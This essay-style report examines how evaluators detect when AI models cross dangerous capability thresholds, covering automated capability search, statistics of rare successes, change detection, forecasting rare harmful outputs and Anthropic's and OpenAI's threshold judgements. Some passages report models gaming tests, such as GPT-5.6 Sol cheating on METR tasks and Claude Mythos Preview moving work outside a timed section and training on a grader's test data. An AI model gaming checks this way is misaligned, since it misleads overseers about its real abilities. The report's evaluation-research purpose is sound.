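The search starts from an archive of a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist is given a random selection from the archive and writes a new kind of task as a short computer program, with instructions and a way to mark the answers. It checks the program for errors, tests how easily the subject solves the task, and adjusts the difficulty. It then discards the task if it isn't interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. The subject attempts each surviving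 task several times. The archive records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles. The search produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, advanced mathematics and legal interpretation, at about ten cents a task. GPT-4o solved a new 17-clue version of a famous logic riddle, and the researchers could not find that version online. But it failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations.

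Human volunteers judged 92 per cent of the tasks to be clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic marking, which was slightly too generous. They agreed with it least on the tasks that people rated very difficult. Errors there are a problem because evaluators most want to know about abilities at the limit of what models can do, and a generous marker would produce false alarms.

The search also showed no sign of running out of new tasks. Over the whole run, 27 per cent of the proposals were new enough to keep, and after 5,000 rounds about 20 per cent still were. At that rate, another thousand rounds would have added about 200 tasks. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that they had not found everything GPT-4o could do. Repeated runs ended with similar collections of tasks, so the method is consistent, but the runs may all have missed the same tasks.

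Nobody has to name the ability in advance, which answers part of the sceptic's argument. But the scientist model still has to propose the task, and it has had the same kind of training as the subject. In the GPT-4o experiment, the subject also got only a step-by-step prompt, the second rung of the elicitation ladder. A search like this would have tried many tasks that GPT-3's developers did not, but with ordinary prompts it would have recorded multi-step arithmetic as a failure. Lu and colleagues tested models that were already public and do not report finding a dangerous ability before anyone else did.

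### The abilities missing from the record

Discovery times are known only for abilities that someone found, which makes evaluators look faster than they are. Suppose a new model has ten new abilities. Evaluators find six in the first week, users find two more later that year, and nobody ever finds the last two. A report written after a month would list six abilities, all found within a week. A report written after a year would list eight, but any average discovery time would still leave out the two that nobody found.

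Hacking is also an unusually favourable example. Evaluators had been testing for it for years, a computer can check whether an attack worked, and many security experts were available to help. An ability to manipulate people over several months would take much longer to test, however well prepared the evaluators were. The Mythos and Astra cases are good evidence that developers quickly recognise an ability they have named and can measure easily, but they provide little evidence about how quickly developers would recognise other abilities.

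A developer could estimate what its evaluators miss by retesting its old models. It has the weights of models it released two or three years ago, its evaluators' original reports, and much better elicitation methods than they had. If it ran an automated search on those models, each ability it found that was missing from the original report would be a late discovery with a known minimum delay. The estimate would still omit abilities that today's methods miss, but it would include some that the published cases cannot.

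## How much testing does it take to notice a crossing?

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra exploited software flaws so often that anyone who ran the tests could hardly miss the ability. An ability that works once in a hundred attempts is much easier to overlook, and whether evaluators see it depends partly on how many attempts they can run.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because e^−3 is about 0.05. This is the bound used in the first section for a model that failed 128 times. After 300 attempts with no successes, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent.

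The same equation gives the number of attempts an evaluator needs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

| True success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Testers can run thousands of attempts when each is a short program that a computer can mark, but this is impractical for long tasks. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview only ten attempts at its simulated attack on a company network, and the model succeeded three times. If it had failed all ten, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent.

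The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a model always finds 1 per cent of software flaws and never finds the rest. Its average success rate is 1 per cent, but 300 attempts at a single flaw would have a 99 per cent chance of all failing. Spreading the attempts over ten flaws would raise the chance of seeing a success only to about 10 per cent. To reach the 95 per cent in the table, the evaluator would have to test the model on 299 different flaws.

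Nor do extra attempts make up for a poor prompt, since they only measure more precisely how often the model succeeds with that prompt.

### Noticing a rise

Evaluators often want to know when a model that already succeeds occasionally begins to succeed more often, for example across successive checkpoints or updates to a product. Statisticians call this problem change detection. In 1971, Gary Lorden published the first theory of how to limit the worst-case delay in detecting a change, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work.

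An evaluator first has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. Let A be the average number of attempts before an alarm goes off when nothing has changed. After a real change, the alarm takes roughly ln(A)/D attempts to go off, where D measures how different the results look before and after the change. If the success rate rises from p to q, D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, like the loss. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each attempt after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the evaluator needs ln(A) nats before sounding the alarm.

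The cumulative sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, uses a running total to detect a change in the success rate. To detect a rise from 1 to 10 per cent, the evaluator adds 2.30 for every success, because a success is ten times as likely after the rise (ln 10 ≈ 2.30), and subtracts 0.095 for every failure, because a failure is slightly less likely. If the total falls below zero, the evaluator resets it to zero. With A = 1,000, the alarm goes off when the total reaches ln(1,000), or about 6.9. While the success rate stays at 1 per cent, the total tends to drift down. At 10 per cent it rises by 0.144 per attempt on average, so it takes about 48 attempts to reach 6.9.

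For a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, the average gain is only 0.0039, and the formula gives a delay of about 1,765 attempts. An alarm that ignored the results and went off at random once in 1,000 attempts would have a shorter average delay, so the formula's figure can't be the shortest possible. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. Waiting for a total of ln(A) guarantees an average of at least A attempts between false alarms, but in practice it usually gives many more, and this extra caution lengthens the delay.

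Under a simpler rule, the evaluator raises an alarm whenever a success comes within 11 attempts of the previous one. If the success rate stays at 1 per cent, this causes a false alarm about once in 1,055 attempts.

| Rise in success rate | Delay by the formula (attempts) | Average delay with the 11-attempt rule (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 48 | 25 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,765 | 301 |

With either method, an evaluator notices a tenfold rise quickly and a doubling slowly. A gradual improvement begins with small rises, so it is harder to catch early.

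### What the change-detection formula assumes

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the success rate before the change and roughly the rate after it, that the change happens all at once, and that attempts are independent. In practice, evaluators estimate the first rate from earlier tests and rarely know the second. If the evaluator sets the running total to detect a rise to 10 per cent but the true rate rises only to 2 per cent, the total still drifts down on average, so the alarm may not go off for a very long time.

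The marking also has to be accurate. If an automatic marker wrongly passes one failed answer in a hundred, a model that can't do the task at all will seem to succeed 1 per cent of the time.

Watching many abilities at once multiplies the false alarms. If an evaluator sets A = 1,000 for each of 100 unrelated abilities and gives the model one attempt at each per round, they should expect a false alarm about every ten rounds. To get back to one in 1,000 rounds, they have to raise A to 100,000 for each ability. By the formula, this increases the delay in noticing a rise from 1 to 10 per cent only from 48 attempts to 80, because the delay depends on the logarithm of A. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the same trade-off for Page's rule, in which the delay grows in proportion to the alarm level while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

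Recording more than success or failure can greatly shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* studies how to detect when a model starts making things up partway through an answer. It tracks 33 numbers for each token and estimates that together they supply about 3.5 nats of evidence per token. That is about 24 times as much as one pass-or-fail attempt supplies about a rise in success rate from 1 to 10 per cent. The estimate relies on a simplified statistical model of those numbers. Evaluators of dangerous abilities can likewise give partial credit. In AISI's network attack, for instance, the number of steps a model completes is informative even when it never finishes.

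### A model of late detection

Even unlimited attempts at a test reveal a crossing only if the test is about the right difficulty. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places every test and every AI model on a single scale of danger, from 0 to 10 in its examples. A test for a level above the model's true level never detects anything, while a test at or below that level may detect the danger or miss it. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound on the model's true level.

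The quality of the tests at each level u is their sensitivity, r(u). If a policy sets its threshold at y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that evaluators know it has crossed is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

At the moment of crossing, y equals y* and the chance is zero, because a model that has only just crossed can't pass any test set above the line, however good the tests are. As the model moves further past the line, it can pass more of them. If r is constant, the chance is 1 − e^(−r(y − y*)), which reaches 95 per cent when the model is 3/r units past the line.

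| Distance past the threshold (units) | Chance of detection, r = 2 | Chance of detection, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 53% |

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests whose results match these two values of r, with the threshold at level 5. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the better tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. The weaker tests are 1.5 steps late when they detect it, and there is a nearly 10 per cent chance that they still haven't detected it when the model reaches the top of the scale.

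The results are much worse if evaluators stop writing harder tests soon after the threshold. Bova and colleagues cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, which left only one unit of good testing beyond the threshold. The better tests then missed the crossing about 10 per cent of the time and the weaker ones about 40 per cent. When they instead moved the threshold up to where testing was already sparse, both sets missed it more than 80 per cent of the time.

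They suggest competition as one possible cause. In their simulation, developers spend heavily on tests at first, then cut back under pressure to release new models. The early tests measure the danger accurately for some time, but models eventually become too capable for them, and the error increases sharply just past the threshold. Accurate results below the threshold are therefore weak evidence that the same tests will work above it.

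### Two weaknesses of the model

A single scale of danger simplifies the mathematics but is hard to match to real models, because a model may be much better than its predecessor at hacking and hardly better at biology. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, and they propose extending their mathematical model to several related scales. They also found r hard to work out for any real set of tests, so their figures illustrate how detection can fail but don't estimate how late it will be.

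The other weakness is the assumption that tests never give a false positive, which makes more sensitive tests always better. But a test may suggest an ability that the model lacks, perhaps because the answers were in its training data. Using the highest level detected as the estimate makes this worse, since one false positive at a high level is enough to set it. If evaluators run 100 independent tests above a model's true level, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one wrongly indicates a crossing is 63 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Removing it would mean weighing late detection against false alarms, as change detection does.

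### Testing below the line

Under this model, evaluators can get advance warning by setting an alarm level below the threshold they care about. If r = 2 and the alarm level is 1.5 units below the threshold, there is a 95 per cent chance that they will notice the AI model has passed the alarm level by the time it reaches the threshold. On average, they notice when the AI model is 0.5 units past the alarm level and still 1 unit below the threshold.

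This quantifies Karnofsky's suggestion of testing for an easier task that any dangerous model could also do. To convert the distance into time, evaluators need to know how fast models are moving up the scale. The easier task still has to be a true prerequisite for the dangerous one.

Anthropic's early safety policy mentioned a margin of this kind, a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It said it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

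A lower threshold also triggers an alarm for models that will never reach the higher one. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the developer has promised to do in response. If the alarm only leads to more thorough testing, triggering it early has little downside. If it stops a release, developers will be tempted to raise the threshold.

### How often developers test

A crossing that happens just after a round of testing goes unnoticed until the next one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months and evaluators test every six, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, for example from ten hours to 28. Testing every three months would limit the growth to 1.7-fold, and monthly testing to 1.2-fold. A four-month doubling time is plausible for hacking, since AISI estimated 4.7 months in February 2026 and the next models exceeded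 that trend.

Anthropic originally set a three-month interval between evaluations. One round finished three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several attempts, although it believed the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Anthropic might therefore prefer fewer, better tests, since poorly prompted tests could easily reveal less than well-prompted ones run half as often.

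Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the new version commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models, as well as models used only inside the company if Anthropic decides that these pose significant further risks. This schedule doesn't quite set a deadline for testing, because a company could base a report on tests it ran months earlier. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps the Risk Reports but says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

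OpenAI has described its testing as tied more to new models than to dates. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations, intended to keep up with more frequent model updates, and slower "deep dives" by experts. OpenAI may change this approach, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version of the framework. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work to strengthen monitoring at every stage of training.

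Testing every new model is more useful than testing on fixed dates when most of the improvement arrives with new models, as it did with Mythos and Astra. But an old model can gain an ability between updates when someone builds better tools or finds a better prompt. A sensible policy would test at each new model or fixed date, whichever comes first, and at checkpoints during long training runs.

### Forecasting a success that nobody has seen

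A developer may test a model with a few thousand requests, while a popular model answers billions, so an output too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such outputs from tests in which none had yet occurred.

For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer contains the behaviour in question. A request that doesn't produce the behaviour on one try might have a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference matters when millions of people use the model. They then measure how the highest probability in the sample rises as the sample grows. If p is the highest probability expected among n requests, they find that −ln p falls roughly as a power of n.

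Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in 10,000 attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 1,000. If p is the success rate of the most effective request, then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when the number of requests increases tenfold. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the best of 10,000 requests should work 0.6 per cent of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 2 per cent. In practice, the researchers fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test sample.

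They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. Another model wrote 100,000 requests per substance. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. Their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would falsely reassure a developer.

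A factor of ten is a wide margin. Most of these tests also measured only the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one request would work more than half the time.

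Many requests that each carry a small risk can together carry a large one. If each of a million requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, at least one will almost certainly produce them, although any single request would look safe in an ordinary test.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a few requests to many with the same model, whereas PassUntil extrapolates from small models to a larger one. Their forecasts can therefore warn of a behaviour before users see it, but not before the model can produce it. The elicitation probability may also be low because the model usually refuses, rather than because it lacks the knowledge.

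Evaluators still have to name the behaviour before they can measure it. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the test requests. That may hold for ordinary customers, but someone trying to misuse a model will change approach after each failure. The researchers did not test such changes, and they checked the forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

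### Comparing checkpoints without naming a task

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the distribution of answers to the same prompt changes across successive checkpoints. This doesn't require anyone to name a behaviour in advance or decide which answers count as successes. For any point in training, the method pools the answers from several checkpoints before it and several after it, then estimates how well the best possible classifier could tell which group an answer came from. The measure is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they can always be told apart. It belongs to the same mathematical family as D in the delay formula.

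They first tried the method on finished models, varying a number in the prompt instead of the checkpoint. When they asked whether a number was larger than 42, an instruction-trained Mistral model's answers changed sharply at 42, as they should if the model can compare numbers. The base models showed no such change. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia models' output did change abruptly between 2020 and 2021, but this had nothing to do with a new ability. The probable cause is that Pythia encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token each and those from 2021 upwards as two.

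The results from training were similarly hard to interpret. Pythia's answers to very short prompts, such as a single digit or "You", seemed to change sharply near training steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. But each change affected only one checkpoint, and the next one answered much as before. A developer who treated each change as a new ability would have raised three false alarms.

Comparing six checkpoints on each side of a point, instead of one, averages out most of these blips but delays the alarm. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a developer using the method during training would have to wait about 6,000 steps after a change to complete the comparison. Arnold and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters and collected only ten tokens per answer, far too few to show whether a model can plan an attack or write a long program.

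They propose automatically monitoring many prompts on different subjects, without designing a score for each. This would partly answer the sceptic's point that a test detects only what someone thought to test for. Someone would still have to choose the prompts, but a prompt about computer security is easier to write than a test of every ability a model might acquire in that field. If the answers to these prompts changed and stayed changed, evaluators could give the model several hundred attempts at finding different software flaws, to learn whether it had gained an ability or only a new way of phrasing its answers.

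## What happens when the tests can no longer settle the question?

Evaluators learn most from a test when a model passes some of it and fails the rest. By 2026 the best models passed nearly everything in several tests that developers relied on, a condition called saturation. Developers then had to decide on other grounds whether a model had reached a capability level defined in their safety policies.

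### When a model outgrows the test

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure with this problem. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on them and fits a curve to the success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. If a model succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than any of them, and one or two extra failures can change the estimate substantially.

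In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. The problem had begun in February with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of about 12 hours had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where Cotra works, had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The interval was so wide that Opus 4.6 might have been hardly better than its predecessor, at about five hours, or already well past the 24 hours or so that Cotra had forecast in January for the best model at the end of the year.

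Cheating widens the range further. In June METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under a third scoring method. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about a year and a half of progress. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a job should count cheating as failure. But that rule gives only a minimum for what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to finish the task honestly.

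The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

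New tests can saturate quickly too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a set of tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. The testers had expected the time horizon on these tasks to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra came close to saturating the set in 2026, and the testers could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

METR has since revised its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful.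 In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are informative because models still fail them, but the result now depends partly on what METR's staff consider useful. This trade-off is hard to avoid because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check. Those tasks are also the easiest to build tests from, so the most objective tests tend to saturate first.

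A developer can instead measure how models do in its own daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent. This suggests that they succeed half the time on tasks of roughly three hours or a little less, far below METR's figures for models released months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that real ability is also growing much more slowly than forecasts based on those charts. The claim about the current level is convincing, but the one about growth is less so, because OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled in seven months. Success rates also varied widely around the average, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for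 writing the code that serves models to users.

### What the wording of the thresholds leaves open

Even a clear result has to be judged against the wording of a threshold. The first condition for the Critical level, described earlier, requires exploits for what OpenAI calls "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's attack on the browser ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file, and its attack on the operating system gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI had to infer from so few systems that the model could do the same to many. The inference is reasonable, because a model that can break two kinds of well-defended software can probably break more. But someone could accept every result and still doubt that the model can exploit "many" such systems.

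A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 level, for known chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Whether the help counts as significant depends partly on what it is compared with. Anthropic compares it with what people could achieve using the tools available in 2023. Another evaluator might compare it with a textbook or with last year's models, and get a different answer. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview had reached the level.

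The same word appears in CB-2, the level for new weapons far more destructive than anything in the past. Anthropic acknowledges that on a very literal reading Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already passed it, because they make expert teams more productive in general. It chose a narrower reading, which requires help resembling constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that Mythos Preview fell short. It also said it would probably revise the wording, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold. Publishing both readings was honest, but it is awkward that the company had to choose between them after seeing the results.

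The threshold for automated AI research is hard to apply even though it contains a number. As defined in April 2026, a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. To check the second condition, someone has to measure the pace of progress, choose an earlier period to compare it with, and work out how much of the difference is due to AI. That last step is necessary because hiring more people or buying more chips could also double the pace.

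### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks that it thought any model would have to master before it could dramatically speed up research. This was a version of Karnofsky's easier test, in which failure rules out the more dangerous ability. Claude Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, passed almost all of the tasks. In one, it made a piece of code run 399 times as fast, while a person would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold improvement. It fell short only on writing a compiler, where it scored 77.2 per cent against a standard of 90. Because a model could pass these tasks and still be unable to dramatically speed up research, the tests no longer showed whether a model had that ability.

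The tests had also become harder to mark. The model cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. In one task it moved the calculation outside the timed section, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it. The company excluded those runs. It also found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context when some could use a million, but rerunning the older model's tests did not change Anthropic's earlier conclusions.

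With its concrete tests saturated, Anthropic turned to trends in performance, which it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and to reports from its staff, which it calls inherently subjective. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the model's tools. Anthropic suspected that talking with these people would have lowered the numbers, as it had with the previous model, but it did not do so.

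Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly because of its experience using the model every day. The official responsible for the policy judged that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In one of the failures Anthropic described, the model was asked to make some code faster and ended by running about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Such examples show a weakness, but they cannot measure how much the model speeds up research despite it.

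Anthropic said that it held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Late in the evaluation, it had also found oversights that risked making it too confident in monitoring models through their written reasoning, and it was not sure that it had found all such problems. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

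### A bend in the capability trend

The trend analysis uses the index of general ability mentioned earlier to try to get around saturation. Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, using item response theory, which places models and tests on a single scale. In the simplest version of the theory, a model of ability θ has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)) on a test of difficulty b. A model can get an index value even if it has taken only some of the tests.

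The formula also explains why saturated tests are of little use. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73 per cent. A model four units above the test's difficulty scores 98.2 per cent, and one more unit raises its score only to 99.3 per cent. A few marking errors would hide that difference. Most of the tests in Anthropic's collection were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's value on the index was very uncertain.

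Anthropic then plotted the index for its best models against time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. This gave the ratios of 1.86 to 4.3 reported earlier. A ratio near one would have ruled out a large acceleration from any cause, including AI. Because the ratios were well above one, Anthropic had to find the cause.

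Anthropic argued that AI had not caused this one. In interviews, the staff who made the important advances said the models of the time had given them little help. The company considers these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details are confidential. Staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times that much help, since research also depends on computing power for experiments.

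It also pointed out that the rise up to Claude Mythos Preview reflected the work of earlier models, so the rise was not evidence of what this model would contribute. But this also means the analysis could not rule out that Claude Mythos Preview would speed up research, since that effect would appear only in its successors.

Later estimates stayed above the old pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then put it at 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included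 models Anthropic had not yet released.

By then the explanation had also changed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI probably now accounted for most of it, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The evidence was still weaker than the precise figures imply. METR warned that the index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

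### Acting when a crossing cannot be excluded

Developers had faced this kind of uncertainty in biology a year earlier. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic said it had ruled out the relevant level of risk for every earlier model but could not clearly do so for this one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

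Both companies had shifted the burden of proof, so that a developer adds protections once tests stop showing that a model lacks the ability, rather than waiting until tests show that the model has it. The two rules lead to the same decision while tests are informative, but only the new rule requires protections for a model that has passed every prerequisite test without demonstrating the full ability. OpenAI's first notice about Astra said the company "cannot rule out" a crossing, and its September finding was that it had detected one.

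Suppose a missed crossing would cause a loss of M, a false alarm would cause a loss of F, and the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is p. Acting early has the lower expected loss when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed crossing would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act at anything above a 1 per cent chance. Estimates of 5 and 30 per cent would then both justify acting, so the developer can decide without a precise test.

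False alarms do cause harm, including to safety. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. At first, it also gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. If Astra had not been that capable, defenders would have lost time for nothing. People would also learn to ignore the classification after repeated false alarms.

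The size of F may explain why Anthropic treated two thresholds differently in the same document. It applied the protections for CB-1 without settling whether Claude Mythos Preview had reached that threshold. For automated research, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Filters for questions about weapons are a fairly light burden, so F is small. No filter stops a developer's own models from speeding up its research, and the obvious response, slowing down, is a heavy burden. The cut-off for p is then much higher, which gives people a reason to argue about the exact value of p.

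### Drawing the line early

Less depends on that argument if a developer places a tripwire, in Karnofsky's sense, well below the point of danger. Anthropic meant its research threshold as an early warning of this kind, to be crossed near the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI. A model could therefore cross it while the immediate risk was still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

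The version of the policy that took effect in July moved towards precaution. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, the test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause. To prevent the test from being met, interviews crediting human researchers would have to make AI an implausible cause, which is harder than casting doubt on its role. However, using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes the test less precautionary, because a doubling is harder to reach.

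A safety margin also shrinks when progress speeds up. If a developer places a tripwire one year of ordinary progress below the dangerous level, doubling the pace leaves only six months. A change of slope in an index like Anthropic's becomes clear only after several new models, and the company publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months. Much of the margin could therefore be gone before outsiders learned of the crossing. The threshold for automated research deserves particular care because a model that crosses it shortens the time left before every other threshold.

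### Disagreement after the evidence is in

Setting a threshold in advance is meant to prevent an argument later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave a reason to doubt that this would work in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He described an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by making the danger common knowledge, so that nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that no such signal would precede artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work), and that people waiting for one would wait too long.

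Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people often respond to danger without a decisive signal. Evidence builds up, somebody speaks out, and it gradually becomes less embarrassing to look worried. On this view, there are several ways to get people to act on AI even without an alarm.

A policy threshold is meant to give warning, but in November 2026 people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Within days METR published its assessment, and Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up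 research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised a separate analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above the doubling that the policy requires, so it does not settle whether that requirement was met. The interval is also relative to a period that may have been slow. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore had to take much of METR's judgement on trust. thezvi notes that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate.

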